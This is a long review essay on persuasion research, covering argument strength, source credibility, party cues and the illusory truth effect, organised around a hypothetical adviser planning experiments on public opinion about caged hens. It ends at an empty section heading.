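Many Labs 3, a project in which researchers at many universities repeated well-known psychology experiments, posed a bigger challenge to the interaction. It included a 1983 study by Cacioppo, Petty and Morris of need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys thinking. People who enjoy thinking should respond more to the difference between strong and weak arguments. FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, classes the outcome as mixed. The 2,365 participants found the strong arguments more compelling than the weak ones by about 0.37 standard deviations (plausible range 0.29 to 0.45), but the gap was not reliably larger for people who enjoyed thinking.

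Petty and Cacioppo replied that the Many Labs 3 replication had limitations. Luttrell, Petty and Xu (2017) then found the interaction with a revised procedure but not with the Many Labs 3 procedure. Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017), in *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, praised this work as good science and repeated the comparison at nine sites with 1,219 people. They also found the interaction with the revised procedure, but it was much smaller than the earlier estimate. They found no reliable evidence that the revised procedure worked better than the old one, but still recommended using it with large samples.

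The interaction is probably real, but the early experiments probably exaggerated it. Even so, it may matter in practice. Ebersole and colleagues report an f² of 0.025, just above the conventional benchmark of 0.02 for a small effect. If half the participants read strong arguments and half read weak ones, the gap between the two groups grows by about 0.3 standard deviations for each standard deviation of need for cognition. If the average gap were 0.4, it would be about 0.1 among people one standard deviation below the average in need for cognition and about 0.7 among people one standard deviation above it.

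Strong arguments had a clear advantage over weak ones even in the data that failed to show an interaction with how much people thought, and this main effect was never in dispute. That is good news for the adviser, although people can find an argument compelling without changing their minds. If the advantage were the same however little people thought, she could also run her experiment on attentive volunteers and apply the result to a less attentive public. Wong's experiment with a fictitious character suggests that it is the same, but the weight of the evidence is against this, and the adviser should assume that her volunteers will show a larger effect than the public would.

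Distraction usually makes a strong message less persuasive, because it interrupts the favourable thoughts the message would have prompted. It can make a weak message *more* persuasive by interrupting the listener's objections. Simply Psychology traces this finding to experiments in 1964 and 1976. It implies that a weak argument against cages might persuade more people over a noisy breakfast than in a quiet laboratory. The adviser could test this by having some of her participants read while doing something else, and measuring how far the weak arguments move them.

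### How weak is weak?

The size of an argument-quality effect depends on how bad the weak arguments are. Petty and colleagues adapted theirs from a message that its designers had called "very weak", and the students rated the quality of the weak set at 4.5 out of 11 and the strong set at 8.9. People who can tell such different sets apart can't necessarily detect smaller differences in quality. In a real debate about cages, few campaigners would cite a friend's career, and their bad arguments would have subtler faults, such as a study with no proper comparison group. Van Enschot and colleagues used faults like that in their exam article, and the students' opinions didn't change detectably. The adviser should therefore take her weak arguments from things that people say about hens.

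*Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices that a persuader might face, such as whether to tell a story or whether to stress gains or losses. The typical choice made an average difference of about 0.10 as a correlation, or 0.2 as a standardised effect. The gap of 0.37 in Many Labs 3 is therefore large for this field, although it is a gap in how people rated the arguments.

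Even when the average effect is clearly positive, the effect in the next study can be hard to predict, because it varies with the topic, the audience and the wording. In their review, O'Keefe and Hoeken calculated the range in which a new study's result would probably fall, and found that it typically included both positive and negative values. The usual experiment on argument quality compares one strong message with one weak message on one topic, which for decades was often a university exam. If the strong message does better, the reason may be some peculiarity of the two texts. Recruiting more participants doesn't solve this problem, because they all read the same two texts. The adviser needs many pairs of arguments, on several aspects of the cage debate.

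Some evidence comes from other kinds of message. Schreiner, Appel and colleagues put arguments into stories and found that stories with strong arguments were more persuasive than stories with weak ones, even though a plot might distract readers from the reasoning. The size of the advantage depended on what readers had thought beforehand. The exam pattern also appeared in a 1983 experiment using a magazine advertisement in which a celebrity or an ordinary person endorsed a fictitious product.

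Another limitation is that most participants were undergraduates who read or heard one message about an invented proposal, only once. Simply Psychology contrasts this with an advertising campaign that runs for months, or a friend who keeps returning to the same argument. Students are also used to reading what people in authority ask them to read, which probably makes them more attentive than the general public.

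### Unwelcome arguments

The exam was new to most of the students, and no political party had a position on it. Many people already have a view about cages, and they may look much harder for flaws in an argument they don't want to accept.

*People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) reports on three experiments in which people evaluated good and bad arguments about political topics. Their prior beliefs about the topic mattered more to their evaluations than the quality of the arguments did. *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation* (Yousefi, Deans-Browne et al., 2026) reports a similar result from two experiments on immigration with 840 British adults. Everyone read the same texts, but people who felt favourable toward immigrants rated the pro-immigrant arguments as stronger, while people who were opposed rated the anti-immigrant arguments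 as stronger.

The bias appears even when logic alone determines whether an argument is valid. In PsyPost's *New research demonstrates that political ideology can taint logical reasoning*, the psychologist Anup Gampa says that liberals were better at spotting flawed arguments for conservative beliefs, and conservatives at spotting flawed arguments for liberal ones. So people who miss a flaw in an argument for their own side may be able to see the same flaw in an argument for the other side.

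Some of this may be reasonable. A person with good grounds for thinking that hens suffer in cages also has grounds for suspecting a study that finds they don't. But those grounds can't excuse a mistake about whether a conclusion follows from its premises. These experiments measured how people rated arguments, so they don't show how much anyone's opinion would have changed.

Biased scrutiny could distort the adviser's result, and an average would hide the distortion. Suppose people who already dislike cages don't examine arguments they agree with, so they move 6 points after strong arguments against cages and 5 after weak ones. People who defend cages examine every argument, and move 4 points after strong ones and not at all after weak ones. If 80% of the public dislikes cages, strong arguments will move average opinion 5.6 points and weak ones 4 points, so weak arguments can produce 71% of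 the shift. If only 20% dislikes cages, the figures are 4.4 points and 1 point, and weak arguments can produce 23% of the shift. Each group responds the same way in both cases, but the first public looks much less responsive to reasons. The adviser should report the two groups separately and repeat the experiment with arguments in favour of cages.

Giving people a personal stake won't necessarily make them fairer. Johnson and Eagly's (1989) review, *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion*, concluded that the effect of involvement depends on whether a person's values, their prospects or the impression they make on others are at stake. The exam affected students' prospects, whereas for most people cages are a question of values. *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, a dissertation with two experiments, argues that even when prospects are at stake,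 people will process a message without bias only if they have few existing ideas about the topic. Its results gave this some support.

Knowing more about a topic may not make people respond more to supporting information either. Stiff had expected it to, but the correlations were 0.22, 0.20 and 0.26 for people with low, moderate and high knowledge. One of his explanations was that knowledgeable people hold firmer views and are better at arguing back.

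A simple prompt may do more to help people judge arguments. People often accept weak arguments about climate change and reject strong ones, but *Simple Logic Warnings Improve Climate Argumentation Across Prior Beliefs and Political Identities* reports, as its title indicates, that warnings about faulty logic help people on both sides. Similarly, the Dutch students in the study by Hustinx and colleagues noticed the difference between solid and flimsy evidence only when they had to rate each argument as they read it. If the adviser's participants know they are supposed to look for flaws, she will learn how well people can judge arguments rather than how well they usually do.

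### One process or two

Kruglanski and Thompson's single-process theory, the unimodel, explains the exam experiment differently. In this theory, "if the Carnegie Commission recommends an exam, it is probably a good idea" and "if test scores stopped falling, the exam is probably a good idea" are both inferences from evidence. The second takes more effort because its evidence is spread over a long recording, while the commission's name takes a second to read. On this account, students with little at stake used only the commission's name, while students with more at stake also used the evidence in the recording.

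Kruglanski and Thompson also argue that researchers often chose cues that were less relevant to the issue than the arguments were. When the two are equally relevant, they say, the difference between the routes tends to disappear. The exam experiment is open to this criticism. Participants rated how qualified the speaker was on an 11-point scale, and the Carnegie Commission scored only 1.1 points higher than the high-school class. Strong arguments raised the same rating by 2.7 points. The experiment therefore compared the effect of a large difference in arguments with that of a small difference in sources, and some of the arguments' effect may have come from the impression they gave of the speaker.

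Defenders of the two-route theory reply that the same fact can influence people in different ways. A tired patient may accept advice because it comes from a doctor, while one about to have major surgery may study that doctor's credentials closely. But as Simply Psychology notes, if a fact can act as a cue, an argument or a bias on someone's thinking, a researcher can explain almost any result afterwards by choosing the right role for it. The problem is worse because researchers seldom measure elaboration directly. They often infer that people were thinking when strong arguments persuade them more than weak ones.

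The adviser doesn't have to choose between the theories, but she can't use the argument-quality effect as evidence that people were thinking. She should measure thinking separately, for example by recording how long people read and asking them to list their thoughts. She should also make her strong and weak arguments equally easy to follow, as Petty and colleagues did, according to their pretest. If the strong arguments were harder, people might fail to respond to them because they didn't have time to follow them.

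## Measuring the pull of the source

To isolate a source effect, a researcher keeps the message the same and changes only the name attached to it. Petty and colleagues did this in the exam experiment by attributing the message to either the Carnegie Commission or the high-school class. Because they assigned listeners to the two names at random, any difference in opinion between the groups had to come from the name or from chance.

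An older method was to compare people who happened to trust a source with people who didn't. One such study found that a film changed opinions less among viewers who thought it was propaganda. Hovland and Weiss (1951) pointed out that those viewers might be generally suspicious of the mass media and hard to persuade no matter who made the film. So they assigned the source themselves and asked people for their opinions without mentioning the source.

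The adviser can do the same with an argument against cages, telling some readers that a vet wrote it and others that a campaigner did. She should then ask both what they think about cages and whether they trust the author, because the source can affect trust much more than opinion. In *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions*, Americans read about proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Trust in the messenger was 1.0 points out of 10 higher among Republicans and 1.3 higher among Democrats when the messenger belonged to their own party rather than the other one. Support for the technology was only about 0.4 higher.

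### How much a name adds

Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel (2010), in *The Effects of Source Credibility in the Presence or Absence of Prior Attitudes*, combined 53 comparisons between credible and less credible sources, covering 4,502 people. Immediately after the message, the credible source had an advantage of 0.35 assuming the true effect was the same in every study, or 0.42 allowing it to differ. The second figure is probably the better guide, since the results varied more than chance would explain. In Hovland and Weiss's experiment, for example, the advantage was 0.83 for an article about atomic submarines and 0.03 for one about the future of movie theatres.

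These averages are about twice the effect of a typical choice in message design. But Kumkale and colleagues kept only studies in which people found one source more credible than the other, so a name that doesn't change how credible people find the source should have a smaller effect. They also couldn't compare the source effect with the argument-quality effect, because few of the studies varied the strength of the arguments.

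The advantage depended heavily on whether people already had an opinion. The last column of the table shows how much of it remained when people were measured again, about two weeks later on average.

| Listeners | Immediate advantage | Later advantage |
|---|---|---|
| No prior opinion, little or moderate knowledge | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| No prior opinion, high knowledge | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Prior opinion, little or moderate knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 |
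| Prior opinion, high knowledge | 0.24 | 0.16 |

Among people with a prior opinion, the effect of knowledge was small enough to be chance. Personal stakes also made almost no difference to them. The credible source's advantage was 0.33 when the topic affected their immediate interests and 0.31 when it didn't. In the exam experiment, the source mattered much more when the stakes were low, but the exam was a new idea to most of those students. Kumkale and colleagues conclude that people rely on the source mainly when they have neither an opinion of their own nor the means to form one from the message.

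Most adults in the imaginary country already have some view about cages, so the adviser should expect a source effect of around 0.3 rather than 0.75. If opinions have a spread of 30 points on a 100-point scale, an effect of 0.3 is 9 points. The estimate is rough, partly because Kumkale and colleagues had to infer from each study's topic whether the participants had prior opinions.

### When the source fades

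The table also shows the source effect shrinking over time. It shrank most, by 0.51, when people had no prior opinion and encountered the message only once. The effect of messages with no source fell by only about 0.07 over a similar period, so the influence of the content lasted better than the influence of the source.

The same process can make a distrusted message *more* persuasive over time. During the Second World War, Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield measured the opinions of American soldiers who had seen an army propaganda film. Nine weeks after the film, these soldiers' opinions differed more from those of soldiers who hadn't seen it than they had after five days. The researchers called this the sleeper effect. They attributed it to people first discounting a message because of its source, then forgetting the source but remembering the arguments.

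That explanation had to be revised because, as Kumkale and Albarracín recount in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (2004), people in later experiments could still name the untrustworthy source when asked. Hovland and Weiss proposed that people no longer connected the source with the message when they thought about the topic. Later, Pratkanis and colleagues ran 17 experiments and found the effect mostly when people learned about the source after reading the message.

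By 1973 two reviewers thought the sleeper effect was so unreliable that researchers should stop looking for it. Kumkale and Albarracín's review supports a narrower version of the effect. Persuasion grew over time when the arguments were convincing and the reason for distrust had made a strong impression at first. It grew more when people were able and motivated to think about the message, and when they learned the reason for distrust after the message.

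A poll taken months after a conversation should therefore reflect the arguments more, and the speaker's identity less, than a questionnaire given the same afternoon. But someone who forgets the source of a claim can also forget a good reason to doubt it. For example, a man might read that caged hens live longer, then learn that an egg producer made up the figures. If he later remembers only the claim, his opinion will have moved away from the truth, even though the source no longer affects it.

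A source's influence doesn't always fade. In a 1953 experiment by Kelman and Hovland, the credible source began with an advantage of 0.35. Three weeks later, the advantage was 0.75 among people the researchers reminded of the source and 0.02 among the rest. Someone who consults the same AI system every day is reminded of the source every day. *How people can become persuaded by weak messages presented by credible communicators* (Albarracín, Kumkale and Poyner-Del Vento, 2017) also describes a sleeper effect for the source, which favours weak arguments from a trusted speaker.

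### Party against policy

In politics, the source cue is often a party's position. Tappin and Hewitt write in *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment* that perhaps hundreds of survey experiments have shown that such cues influence opinion. The most striking results come from a small experiment with students.

For *Party Over Policy*, Cohen (2003) recruited 48 liberal and 31 conservative students with firm views and gave them a made-up newspaper report about a welfare plan. In one version, a family with one child would get almost $800 a month, along with food stamps, full medical insurance and two years of college tuition. In the other, it would get $250 a month and partial insurance for at most a year and a half. Half the students read that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans supported the plan, and the other half read the reverse.

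On a seven-point scale, liberals rated the plan 5.46 when Democrats supported it and 3.15 when Democrats opposed it. Conservatives rated it 5.49 with Republican support and 2.69 without. Neither group showed a detectable preference for the plan that fitted its ideology, although nearly everyone remembered the details correctly. Cohen also asked the students how much different factors had shaped their opinions. They rated the details of the proposal at 5.71 out of 7 and the views of the typical Democrat or Republican at 3.25. The adviser therefore can't measure source effects by asking people what persuaded them.

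However, Cohen did not follow the rule of changing only the name. The report quoted politicians, whose remarks changed with their parties' positions. A Democrat said the plan would ease the burden on the poor when Democrats supported it, but a Democrat called it a mere band-aid when they opposed it. Some of the apparent party loyalty may have been a response to these remarks.

Bullock's (2011) *Online Appendix to "Party Cues and Policy in an Informed Electorate"* describes two much larger experiments with nearly the opposite result. Americans read a news article about a bill to expand or cut Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Each bill's supporters made the same case for it whichever party they belonged to. The table gives Bullock's results, and his conversion of Cohen's, as percentages of the opinion scale's length.

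| | Participants | Text | Effect of reversing the policy | Effect of reversing the party cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen | 28 to 79 strongly partisan students per study | One or two paragraphs on the policy | 15–21% | 25–43% |
| Bullock | 2,473 and 3,713 US adults | Ten paragraphs on the policy | 21–28% | 9–11% |

Roughly nine in ten of each party's legislators voted together in both Cohen's study and Bullock's first experiment, so the cues were about equally strong, but the participants were very different. Cohen had picked students from the ends of the political scale, for whom a party's position presumably means more than it does for the average adult. Bullock's participants also had far more information about the policy.

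Some direct evidence suggests that the amount of information matters. The NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* reports two large experiments in which researchers gave some Americans factual details of a policy and put others in conditions that demanded more mental effort. The details weakened the pull of the party cue, while the extra effort made no significant difference. This is some evidence against the idea that people follow parties to avoid the effort of thinking. But a lack of information doesn't fully explain Cohen's result, because his students had the main facts and ignored them.

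The relative influence of party and substance also depends on the task. Bullock's appendix includes a 1992 experiment by Riggle and colleagues, in which students judged imaginary candidates. When they read about a single candidate, changing his voting record moved their approval by 23% of the scale and changing his party moved it by 3%. When they compared two candidates, the voting records moved approval by 1–2% and party by 10%.

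Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, tested instead whether a cue from a party leader stops people from taking in opposing arguments. In September 2021 they surveyed more than 5,000 Americans who had voted for Donald Trump or Joe Biden, asking each person's views on 5 of 24 policy issues. Before answering, people saw their leader's position, a message arguing against that position, both, or neither. For instance, some Trump voters read about a CIA finding that techniques such as waterboarding rarely produced reliable intelligence.

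The leader's position moved opinion, often further than the arguments did. But the arguments moved people about as far when they knew their leader disagreed as when they hadn't been told the leader's position. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reanalysed the data and confirmed this.

Suppose an argument alone moves Trump voters 6 points against waterboarding, and Trump's view alone moves them 8 points in favour. If the two effects simply add up, voters who see both will end 2 points more in favour. The argument will have reduced the shift by 6 points, but an observer who saw only the combined result would think it had failed. The adviser needs all four groups because she could make the same mistake about a public that hears arguments and endorsements together.

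One limit of the study is that some voters must already have known where Trump or Biden stood, so even those who saw only the message may have read it with their leader in mind. That would hide some of any blunting effect. MIT Sloan's *Americans are more receptive to counter-partisan messages than previously thought* (2023) notes another limit, that the leaders' positions came without the supporting talking points that partisan media usually provide.

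Cohen's and Tappin's findings can be reconciled. Both found that party cues had strong effects, and a cue can outweigh an argument without making people ignore it. But neither study measured the effect of argument quality. Cohen, like Bullock, changed the policy itself, and Tappin and colleagues compared a message with no message. A weak argument might have moved their voters as far as a strong one.

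The political scientist Alexander Coppock argues that groups that disagree tend to move in the same direction when they receive the same information. They can still disagree afterwards. If evidence for a claim has a likelihood ratio of 2, someone who gave the claim a 20% chance should move to 33%, and someone who gave it 80% should move to 89%. The two are nearly as far apart as before, although both have responded correctly.

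Cues are more likely than information to drive groups apart. *Endorsements vs. information* tested messages about vaccination and masks during the Covid pandemic. Expert guidance and nonpartisan information often had positive effects and rarely polarised people. Endorsements by partisan figures often lowered people's intention to get vaccinated, and those by Trump polarised people.

If the adviser finds that opponents and defenders of cages change their opinions in the same direction, both groups are probably responding to something other than party. But an invented study of hen welfare could also have this effect.

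### When trust is reasonable

Hahn, Harris and Corner's Bayesian work suggests that a speaker's reliability is part of the evidence, so the same argument should count for more from some people than from others. A source effect, which has so far looked like a failure to respond to reasons, may therefore be a reasonable response to evidence.

Take the imaginary hormone test again, which comes out positive for 80% of stressed flocks and 20% of unstressed ones. A listener starts with a 30% belief that the hens are stressed, and someone tells her that the test was positive. If the speaker reports results correctly 95% of the time and gets them backwards otherwise, the chance of hearing "positive" about a stressed flock is

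0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77

For an unstressed flock, the probability is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.23. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 3.3, and her belief should rise to 59%. If the speaker is right only 60% of the time, the ratio is about 1.3, and her belief should rise only to 35%. A perfectly rational listener would therefore show a source effect of 24 points.

The speaker's reliability should also change how much argument quality matters. The weak argument was a visitor's impression that the hens looked miserable, with a likelihood ratio of 1.2. Hearing it from the reliable speaker should take the listener to 34%, and hearing it from the unreliable one to 31%. The ideal argument-quality effect is therefore 25 points with the reliable speaker and 4 with the unreliable one. If the adviser runs her experiment with a speaker nobody has reason to believe, she may find a small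 effect and wrongly blame the listeners.

In this example, the source matters most when the argument is strong. For the students in the exam experiment who had little at stake, the source tended to matter more when the arguments were weak. The Carnegie Commission's name added 0.52 to the strong arguments and 0.89 to the weak ones, though the groups were so small that the difference could easily be chance. Even if the difference were real, it wouldn't prove the students irrational. An expert commission's support can be evidence for an exam beyond the arguments in its report, since the commission may know things the report leaves out.

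Cohen's students liked a plan better when it came from the party they would least expect to support it. When Republicans were the supporters, the generous plan scored 4.94 and the stringent one 3.70. This part of their behavior was sensible, because endorsements that go against a speaker's usual leanings are normally more informative. The speaker would not have given them without some reason. Cohen also suggests other explanations, such as a preference for moderates.

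People can take a source's reliability into account when they are told what it is. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* (Nadarevic, Reber and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment by Unkelbach and Greifeneder in which fictitious advisers said whether statements were true. Participants knew how often each adviser was right, for example 50%, 60% or 70% of the time, and used this information. In ordinary life, people have to guess how reliable a source is. In one of the Nadarevic team's own experiments, 87 students in Oslo judged claims about social issues that came with an expert source, such as the University of Oslo, with the name of a layperson in an unrelated job, or with no source. Across the team's experiments, people believed credible sources more, which is reasonable if expertise goes with accuracy.

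Zhang and Rand (2024), in *Sincere or motivated?*, had people judge the accuracy of nonpolitical news headlines and gave them an incentive to judge correctly. Participants still favored advice from members of their own party. That trust is misplaced unless members of their party are better at judging such headlines.

A source effect shows poor judgment by the public only where people trust a source more or less than its reliability warrants. To check this, the adviser needs to know how often the source is right, which no persuasion experiment can measure. If people treat a speaker who is right 60% of the time as though he were right 95% of the time, the hormone report will move them 29 points when it should move them 5. She should count 5 of those points as learning and the other 24 as error.

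### When the source is an AI

The adviser can show everyone the same text and tell only some readers that an AI system wrote it. If those readers respond differently, the label is the cause. Whether they *should* respond differently depends on how accurate the system is, and the study by Jones and colleagues suggests that people judge this poorly without feedback.

Someone in a conversation can answer back, unlike someone reading an argument with a source label. In experiments by Tomaino and Jung, which Tomaino (2026) describes in *From People to Prompts*, participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some that they were talking to a chatbot and others that they were talking to another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies. It was instructed to argue for the opposite of whatever the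 person initially believed.

People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. Tomaino attributes this to people's beliefs about AI. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than a human, and many said that it couldn't really hold an opinion or that its position was fixed in advance. Because they saw little point in trying to change its mind, they left their own position undefended.

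This comparison is less clean than one between two labelled texts. Both groups talked to the same model, but its replies depended on what people wrote. Someone who raised an objection would have received an answer that someone who said little would not have seen. The label could therefore change both which arguments people met and how they responded to them. This doesn't matter if the adviser wants to know the overall effect of believing that one is talking to an AI, but it makes the cause of that effect harder to identify.

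It also isn't clear whether arguing back less is bad. If people let an AI's poor arguments pass, as distracted listeners do, they will respond less to argument quality. But people also argue back to defend what they already think, so someone who feels no need to win against a machine may give its good arguments a fairer hearing than he would give another person's.

The adviser could find out by varying both the label and the quality of the arguments. Suppose strong arguments against cages move people 10 points and weak ones 3 when they think a person is speaking. If the AI label raises these figures to 12 and 9, people are checking the arguments less, and the argument-quality effect has fallen from 7 points to 3. If the figures are 14 and 3 instead, people have become more open to good reasons without becoming easier to fool. The AI would look more persuasive than a human in both cases.

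## Measuring the pull of repetition

Someone who asks an AI system about recipes, shopping and the news might read a dozen times in a year that caged hens sleep badly. If she comes to believe it more without hearing any new reason, that is the repetition effect. Psychologists call it the illusory truth effect when the outcome is a judgment of truth.

In the standard experiment, participants first read a list of plausible but obscure statements, such as "The gestation period of a giraffe is 425 days", sometimes while doing a simple task like rating how interesting they are. After a delay of a few minutes to several weeks, they rate the truth of a list that mixes the old statements with new ones. In a well-designed study, each statement is old for some participants and new for others, so a difference in average ratings can't come from the statements themselves.

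### One earlier look

Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 of these studies, with 31,184 participants, and estimated the effect at 0.37 (plausible range 0.30 to 0.44) after lowering the figure to correct for missing evidence. Small studies give erratic results, so some of them should have found no effect or a negative one. Few did, which suggests that researchers left some such results unpublished. The correction is less accurate when effects vary a lot between studies, as they do here.

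The adviser can't rank repetition's effect of 0.37 against the similar effect of a credible source, because the two come from studies with different designs and outcomes. Ye and colleagues also excluded much of what interests her, including studies that asked people whether they agreed with a statement rather than whether it was true, and studies that showed a statement more than once beforehand. In all but 5 of their 366 comparisons, the same people rated both old and new statements, so the old ones may have stood out by contrast. The five comparisons between separate groups, which are more like comparing citizens who have heard a claim with citizens who haven't, gave an effect of 0.17, with a plausible range of −0.28 to 0.61.

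Repetition raised belief in true and false statements by similar amounts. The size of the effect depended mainly on what happened when people first saw the statement. The table sorts the estimates in two ways, by what people did and by what they learned about the statement.

| At the first showing | Repetition effect (g) |
|---|---|
| People only read or listened | 0.47 |
| People did an unrelated task | 0.42 |
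| People judged whether the statement was true | 0.10 |
| Nothing indicated whether it was true | 0.43 |
| A cue indicated that it was true | 0.70 |
| A cue indicated that it was false | −0.18 |

The effect of repetition nearly disappeared when people judged the truth of each statement at the start. They may have examined the statements more carefully, or some may have later remembered their first answers and repeated them. The protection seems to wear off after about two days, so it may not help much when people hear a claim again a month later.

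On average, people believed a statement less than a new one when they had been given cues that it was false. Feedback had this effect, and so did learning that a particular speaker was unreliable, but simple labels had no reliable effect in the few studies that tested them. General warnings that some statements might be false made no detectable difference.

A label that gives grounds for doubt without calling the claim false may also do little to reduce belief in it. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, had 527 people read claims about invented products. Labels marked some claims as advertising and others as the results of scientific studies. When people rated the claims about a minute later, they believed the ones they had already read more than new ones, and their belief in the advertising claims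 was not reliably lower than in the scientific ones. The results did not differ by whether 20% or 60% of the claims had been labeled as advertising.

In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed 57 young adults trivia statements up to 27 times and a week later asked them to rate how true the statements were. New statements scored 3.64 out of 6 on average. Statements shown once scored 4.26, those shown 9 times 4.78, and those shown 27 times 4.87. The first showing added 0.62 points, and the next 26 together added 0.61. The ratings roughly follow a logarithmic curve, in which each doubling of the showings adds about the same amount.

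Content that varies between exposures may have a different effect. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* reports that multiple exposures to similarly biased online content can cause increasingly large shifts in opinions and voting preferences. But similar content can include new arguments, so repetition alone may not explain these growing shifts.

### Why familiar claims seem true

The most common explanation for the repetition effect is fluency, the ease with which a person takes in a statement. A repeated statement is easier to take in, and people treat this ease as a sign of truth without realising that it came from repetition. People also rate statements as truer when the font is easy to read or the speech is easy to understand, which supports this account. The effect can reverse if people come to associate ease with falsehood.

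Unkelbach and Rom's referential theory adds an account of what happens in memory. Someone who reads that the Pan-American Highway is the longest road in the world already connects the highway with roads, but perhaps not with "longest". Reading the statement strengthens the connection with "longest", so when they read it again, its parts fit together better and it seems truer. The two accounts are compatible, because a statement whose parts fit together is also easier to take in.

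If the referential theory is right, a paraphrase should work about as well as an exact repetition, because it connects the same ideas in the same way. Ye and colleagues found an effect of 0.63 for paraphrases and 0.36 for exact repetitions, a difference that could be due to chance. Paraphrases matter for the adviser because an AI system can repeat a claim many times in different words.

### From trivia to opinions

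Repetition might have less effect on claims that people want to reject than on trivia such as the gestation period of a giraffe. Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues (2024), in *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, showed Americans claims that fitted the views of either climate scientists or climate sceptics. Fifteen minutes later, participants rated the truth of these claims and some new ones. Among people who accepted climate science, seeing a sceptical claim once before raised its truth rating by about 0.5 points on a six-point scale in the first experiment and 0.6 in the second. They still rated new scientific claims higher than repeated sceptical ones, but repetition had closed roughly 70% of the gap.

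Those were claims of fact, even if people disputed them. For evidence on opinions, researchers had long cited a 1989 experiment by Arkes and colleagues, whose result narrowly missed statistical significance. Riesthuis and Woods (2023), in *That’s just like, your opinion, man*, tested the effect of repetition on opinions again in three experiments with 552 people. The statements included general opinions, such as "The refrigerator was the greatest invention of the 1700s", and political ones, such as "The death penalty is one of the best deterrents for violent crime".

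In the first two experiments, participants first marked each statement as a fact or an opinion. In the third, they sorted the statements by topic, such as sports or geography. After playing Tetris for five minutes, they rated how truthful these statements and some new ones were on a seven-point scale. The table shows how much higher the repeated statements scored than the new ones in the second and third experiments, which used the same set of statements.

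| Type of statement | After marking as fact or opinion | After sorting by topic |
|---|---|---|
| True facts | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| General opinions | −0.07 | 0.12 |
| Political opinions | 0.04 | 0.12 |

The repetition effect on opinions appeared only when people sorted by topic. Riesthuis and Woods conclude that recognising an opinion as an opinion gives people some protection against the effect of repetition. The difference between the two experiments is probably too large to be chance for general opinions, but for political opinions it is only 0.08 points, which could easily be chance. The adviser therefore shouldn't assume that people who recognise a political opinion as an opinion are protected when they hear it repeated.

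Riesthuis and Woods also found that repetition lowered the ratings of general opinions that participants had correctly marked as opinions. This may be an artefact of how they selected the opinions. They dropped the repeated opinions that each participant had marked as facts, but they couldn't do the same for the new opinions, which nobody had marked. If people tend to call an opinion a fact when they agree with it, this selection would have removed the repeated opinions they found most convincing.

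Even when repetition had an effect, it shifted ratings of how truthful an opinion seemed by only 2% of the scale's length. Those ratings also don't measure support for a policy, since someone can accept that the death penalty deters crime and still oppose it. The experiments give the adviser a reason to test opinions about cages, but she can't tell from them how much repetition would change those opinions.

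### Believing more, minding less

Repeated exposure to a report of wrongdoing can make the report seem more true but the act seem less wrong. In *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, Pillai, Fazio and Effron texted headlines to 607 Americans for 15 days. Some headlines falsely reported corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals. The next day, participants rated eight of the wrongdoings they had read about and eight new ones.

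On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the truth of the repeated reports at 51.1 and that of the new ones at 47.3. But they rated the repeated wrongdoings as slightly less unethical, at 79.4 compared with 80.9. They also felt less angry about the repeated wrongdoings. This drop in anger statistically accounts for about two thirds of the softer judgment, although this kind of analysis can't prove that it was the cause.

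The softening is small, but more than one study has found it. In *The Moral Repetition Effect*, Effron (2022) reports seven experiments with 3,301 people, who judged many kinds of wrongdoing less harshly when they had read the same description before. The effect disappeared when he told people to base their judgments on reason rather than emotion. In *Replicability and generalizability of the repeated exposure effect on moral condemnation*, Orchinik, Bhui and Rand (2025) also found that people condemned false headlines less after seeing them repeatedly.

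A campaign that keeps repeating the same report about suffering hens might convince more people that the report is true while making each of them mind a little less. The adviser should ask people both whether they believe the report and how much they mind. If the adviser only asked whether cages are wrong, the two effects might cancel out and the poll would show no change.

### Repeating strong and weak arguments

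Cacioppo and Petty found that moderate repetition of a message can also help people tell strong arguments from weak ones. Someone who misses a flaw the first time has another chance to notice it. But Moons, Mackie and Garcia-Marques (2009) found that when people had little involvement in a topic, familiarity made them agree more even with weak arguments. The findings are consistent if involved listeners use the extra hearing to think about the argument, while uninvolved ones only notice that it sounds familiar.

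The adviser could miss this second effect if she only compares strong arguments with weak ones. Suppose that after one hearing, strong arguments against cages move people 10 points and weak ones move them 3. If two more hearings add 3 points to each, the figures become 13 and 6. The argument-quality effect is 7 points in both cases, but weak arguments now produce 46% as much shift as strong ones, up from 30%. She therefore needs some groups that hear the arguments several times.

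Obvious repetition can put people off. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment by Koch and Zerback in which participants read a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit system. The interview stated up to seven times that microcredit had reduced poverty in emerging nations. Repetition alone seemed to make the claim more believable, but readers also saw it as an attempt to persuade them, so they trusted the speaker less and rated the claim as less believable. Repetition spread over months of conversations about other things would probably arouse less suspicion than seven mentions in one article.

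### One voice or many

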